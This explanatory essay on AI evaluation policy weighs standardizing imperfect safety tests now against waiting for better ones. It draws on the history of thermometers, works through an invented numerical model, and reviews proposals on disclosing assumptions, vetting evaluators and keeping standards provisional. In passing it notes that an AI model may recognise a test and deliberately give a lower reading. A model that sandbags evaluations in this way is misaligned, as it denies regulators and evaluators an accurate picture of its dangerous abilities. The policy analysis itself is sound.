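Scientists have sometimes started with a poor measure and used it to find a better one. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each thermometer maker kept his own standards "without any agreement or reference to one another", as quoted in *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes. The Royal Society was still trying to bring order to temperature measurement in 1776, when it appointed a committee, according to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*.

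The philosopher Hasok Chang, who wrote a book on this history, explains its central puzzle in The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*. To check that mercury expands evenly as it warms, scientists needed to compare its volume with the true temperature, which required a thermometer they already trusted. A good theory of heat could have told them how mercury expands, but they needed thermometers to develop that theory.

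They escaped the circle by adopting a standard they knew to be uncertain, using it to study heat, and then correcting it. Chang calls this epistemic iteration. The first standard was the human sense of hot and cold. People came to trust early instruments, glass tubes of liquid with no numbers on them, because the liquid rose when they felt warmer and fell when they felt colder.

Scientists then noticed that the instrument sometimes disagreed with sensation. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, it feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second, but the instrument gives a single reading. They decided to trust the instrument over the sensation that had first justified it. Chang gives another example, electron microscopes, which scientists first checked against optical microscopes and then relied on for details that no optical microscope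 could show.

A provisional AI test could start a similar process. When three government institutes ran the same maths benchmark in 2024, differences between their scores led them to find faults in their own software. If they had used three different benchmarks, they would have had little reason to expect the scores to match.

Chang acknowledges that iteration can reach a dead end, as alchemy did, and that researchers then have to start again from somewhere else. Iteration also works only if people are free to overrule the old standard. Regulators judged replacements for the Draize test by how well they matched its results. If scientists had judged thermometers the same way, they would have rejected them because their readings differed from what people felt by touch.

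AI capability may also be harder to measure than temperature, as a METR staff member discusses in *on inventing temperature and the realness of properties*, a blog post about Chang's book. When several methods of different design agree, that suggests they measure one real property. But one AI model may be better at programming and another at translating Latin, so a measure of capability depends on which tasks the evaluator chooses. It is also unclear whether to measure the model alone or with its tools.

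So far, different AI tests agree only in some cases, as Desai and colleagues found for safety benchmarks. Unlike water measured with a thermometer, an AI model may also recognise the test and learn to give a lower reading.

### The case for waiting

A weak official test can do harm if people trust it. Paskov and colleagues want evaluation standards but warn that they could create a false sense that someone is managing the risks, so people might become less vigilant or invest less in other precautions. Extra procedures could also deter new evaluators from entering a field that has too few, and leave existing ones less room to experiment.

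Making a test official would give developers a stronger reason to train for it, especially if the score decided whether they could sell a model. Manheim notes in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that developers often already aim for better scores on known evaluations, or "teach to the test" with similar data.

Abdu and Jacobs are mainly worried about who writes the tests. Powerful companies have sometimes pushed for complicated standards to keep out competitors, or influenced standards through research funding and committee membership. AI companies already design many of the evaluations that governments consult. Abdu and Jacobs argue that these evaluations have the authority of standards without the same deliberation behind them. They want people with relevant expertise and people affected by AI to agree on standards first, and evaluators to then check systems against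 those standards.

Early mistakes can also be hard to correct. In December 2024, Microsoft brought together experts on eight fields, including aviation, medicines and nuclear energy. According to Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, they agreed that early choices in designing a testing system are difficult to undo.

However, Abdu and Jacobs do not simply recommend waiting. They criticise Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for telling a Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI was "in its infancy" compared with the science of testing cars and aeroplanes. In their view, he used this comparison to argue for delaying regulation and funding research instead. Companies keep control of the tests during such a delay, so waiting does not prevent capture.

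Waiting can also last much longer than intended, as it did with hormone screening in the United States, and regulators have to make decisions in the meantime. Manheim argues that even bad evaluations provide some information if people understand what they measure, and that the alternative is often policy made without evidence. This is a stronger argument for running imperfect tests than for making any of them official, because a government can learn from a test without requiring everyone to use it.

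### A worked example

An invented example shows what the choice between standardizing now and waiting depends on. Suppose two dangerous models appear each year for 12 years, 24 in all. A test available now would catch 60% of them, and a better one, ready in four years, would catch 90%. Without an official test, journalists, outside researchers and the developers' own staff might still catch some through informal scrutiny.

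| Policy | Caught in years 1–4 (of 8) | Caught in years 5–12 (of 16) | Total (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the early test for good | 4.8 | 9.6 | 14.4 |
| Wait, with no other scrutiny | 0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Wait, with scrutiny that catches 30% | 2.4 | 14.4 | 16.8 |
| Fix the early test, replace it after year 4 | 4.8 | 14.4 | 19.2 |

Whether to keep an early test permanently or wait for a better one depends on the length of the wait. Let *e*, *b* and *s* be the shares caught by the early test, the better test and informal scrutiny during the wait. If the wait takes up *w* of the *T* years being considered, keeping the early test catches more than waiting when *w*/*T* is greater than (*b* − *e*)/(*b* − *s*). For example, if the early test catches 60% and the better test 90% over a 12-year period, the break-even wait is four years with no informal scrutiny and six years with scrutiny that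 catches 30%.

The wait could plausibly be shorter or longer than six years. OECD test guidelines take roughly three to eight years. An American workplace safety rule can take 10 to 12, according to *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023), a report on lessons from other industries' standards.

Standardizing the early test and later replacing it gives the highest total, provided that the replacement happens. Each year of delay after year 4 lowers the total by 0.6 models. If regulators switch after year 8, the total falls to 16.8, the same as waiting with informal scrutiny. A ten-year delay, as with the LD50 test, would keep the early test in place for all 12 years, and the total would be 14.4.

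The early test also has to be better than whatever it replaces. The example assumes the worst case of false assurance, in which informal scrutiny stops once an official test exists. If the early test caught only 20%, making it the standard and replacing it on time would catch 16 models, fewer than waiting would. If scrutiny continued alongside the test, even a weak test could catch models that scrutiny missed.

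Training for the test could change the result more. Suppose the early test catches 60% in the first year and 10 percentage points less each year after that. It would catch 3.6 models in the first four years instead of 4.8, and replacing it on time would still give a total of 18. If regulators never replaced it, it would catch 4.2 models in all and none from the seventh year onwards. The better test might deteriorate in the same way, so regulators would probably have to replace it too.

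Adopting the early test could also change when the better one arrives. If Chang's account applies and experience with the early test brings the better one forward by a year, the total rises to 19.8. If regulators insist that the better test agree with the early one, as they did with alternatives to the Draize test, it may arrive late or never.

The example leaves out false alarms. If developers also released 20 harmless models a year and the early test wrongly flagged 10% of them, it would raise two false alarms a year while catching 1.2 dangerous models. Misses also differ in severity, since one dangerous model that anyone can download might do more harm than several that their developers can withdraw.

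Nobody knows what share of problems current AI safety tests catch, so a regulator who chooses one today cannot tell whether it catches 60% or 20%. That uncertainty makes the power to withdraw the test more valuable and a permanent choice harder to justify.

### Stating what a test assumes

Regulators could instead require developers to explain why their test results are credible. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) examines the assumptions behind the claim that a model is safe because it could not do a test task. The claim assumes that the developer has considered every relevant way the model could cause harm, and that the testers have drawn out the model's full ability. It also assumes that a model must be able to do the test task before it can do the dangerous one. If there is another route to the same harm, failing the test task does not rule that harm out.

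Conclusions about the next model require more assumptions. For example, developers may plan to stop when a model shows an early warning sign. This plan works only if the sign appears well before the dangerous ability and they test often enough to notice it. Barnett and Thiergart know of no method for predicting how large the gap between the two will be, or whether there will be one.

They propose that developers publish and justify these assumptions and that outside experts review them. If the justifications were inadequate, the developer would have to stop. The review would expose weaknesses that a standard test might hide, because a developer could not simply report a low score.

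Barnett and Thiergart themselves say that many of the assumptions cannot currently be justified, especially for harm that a model might do on its own initiative. Their rule, applied strictly, could therefore halt work on the most advanced models. They accept that consequence, but a government that does not would be tempted to approve weak justifications. It could instead adopt the disclosure and review without the automatic halt. Developers would still run the tests but could not cite them as proof of safety unless the assumptions were justified.

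### Starting with the evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues propose that regulators start by checking what they already can, such as an evaluator's expertise and quality controls. A standards body would identify which questions evaluators can answer reliably and which have no reliable method. Further requirements would take effect as methods matured, and approved evaluators would eventually have to use validated ones.

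Until then, evaluators would have to disclose when no validated method existed for a question. "Insufficient evidence" would count as a proper result. Otherwise, a developer could benefit from withholding information, since an evaluator who sees less may find fewer faults.

Kalkar and colleagues also suggest testing the evaluators, as forensic laboratories test their staff. Examiners could hide practice cases in an evaluator's ordinary work to see whether the evaluator is as careful when nobody seems to be checking. Approval to assess AI tutors, for example, would not automatically allow an evaluator to assess hacking ability.

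Competent evaluators can still be too lenient if they depend on the companies they assess. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if the first refused a top rating. Kalkar and colleagues propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, whose administrator would choose the evaluator.

Phasing in duties may leave the most serious risks unregulated the longest, because their tests are the least mature. Developers would also have little reason to help finish a method that would bring them new obligations. Legislators could reverse that incentive by requiring a precaution, such as restricted access to the model, until a reliable test exists. Developers who wanted the restriction lifted would then have a reason to improve the test.

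### Testing the application as well as the model

In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, Jennifer Dionne, who wrote the nanotechnology study in Microsoft's project, describes uses of nanomaterials that range from delivering drugs to strengthening building materials. The lesson in Microsoft's podcast is that risk depends on the use and on how the product delivers the particles, so regulators should test applications as well as the underlying material.

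Kalkar and colleagues point out that one model could both draft emails and screen job applicants, and that only the second use might need an independent evaluation. An evaluator who knows how a model will be used can also find better results to compare the model's with. For example, an employer could compare a screening tool's decisions with those of experienced recruiters, but there is no agreed answer to whether a general-purpose model is "fair".

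Application tests are less useful against deliberate misuse. Someone planning an attack chooses how to use the model and will not submit that use for approval. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, there may be no company able to test what people do with it. Regulators therefore still need tests of whether the model itself can help with hacking or biological weapons.

Microsoft commissioned Dionne's study and has an interest in its conclusion. It develops AI models, and rules that put more weight on applications could shift some of the testing to its customers. But the conclusion is not simply self-serving, because Microsoft also sells applications and argues for testing both models and applications.

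Checks after release need their own budget. Craig Deckard reports that pharmaceutical regulators have concentrated on testing before sale, and that follow-up studies do not always happen even when required. Limited staff and money are part of the reason. An AI law that focuses mainly on testing before release could create the same imbalance.

### Keeping a provisional standard provisional

Calling a standard provisional achieves little if other rules come to depend on it, as packaging rules for pesticides did on the LD50. An AI law could avoid this by defining its threshold in terms of harm, as Anthropic's draft bill does, and referring to whichever test is currently approved. Regulators could then change the test without an amendment to the law.

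Regulators could give the test an expiry date, so that it would lapse after, say, two years unless its supporters showed that it still distinguished dangerous models from harmless ones. But if a replacement takes ten years to approve, officials will either renew the old test automatically or go years without a test. Regulators would therefore also need a fast way to revise the test and a precaution that applies if it lapses.

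Narayanan and colleagues recommend that the US government support testbeds for monitoring whether AI standards work. They also warn that standards tied to a particular system architecture may not stay useful for long.

Regulators could set performance criteria instead of naming a test. For example, they could accept any method that detects at least 27 of 30 models with a planted dangerous behaviour and wrongly flags no more than three of 30 harmless ones. New methods could then qualify as soon as they met the criteria, but the value of the criteria would depend on the quality of the reference models.

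Developers could also run several approved tests and report only one that their model passes. Suppose five tests each miss a particular dangerous model 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. The model then has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of passing at least one. Regulators could prevent this by choosing the test themselves, or by making developers disclose the results of every approved test they ran.

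Keeping the questions private and changing them regularly would make it harder to train for the test, but would also make the test less transparent, as Manheim notes. Regulators could make up for some of this by publishing the method, some sample questions and each set of questions once they retire it. Independent reviewers could examine the current set in confidence.

A rule that passing a safety test is never enough for compliance would limit false assurance. A developer that passed would meet its duty to test, but would still have to investigate warning signs, report incidents and maintain its safeguards. Companies would reasonably complain that they could not know in advance whether they had done enough. Regulators could partly address this by listing the other duties clearly. They should not promise that passing will protect a company from liability, because companies would then have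 a reason to defend the old test.

Someone would have to carry out these measures. In 2024 Paskov and colleagues proposed a permanent EU taskforce of independent researchers to publish updated evaluation standards, vet outside evaluators and audit their methods. It would also identify evaluations for which a standard would not improve safety, so it could leave some methods unstandardized.

Paskov and colleagues suggested placing the taskforce in either the Scientific Panel or the Advisory Forum under the AI Act. Members of the Panel must be independent of the industry, which offers some protection against capture. The Forum can include industry experts, who know more about the latest models, and it has a permanent seat for one of Europe's standards bodies. The researchers expected that a taskforce in either place might struggle to match industry salaries, and that the need for consensus could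 slow it down.

The taskforce would update its standards about every 12 months, or sooner if it received a credible warning. That is much faster than the OECD's guideline process, but developers release new models more often, so the taskforce would need the power to suspend a failing test between scheduled revisions.
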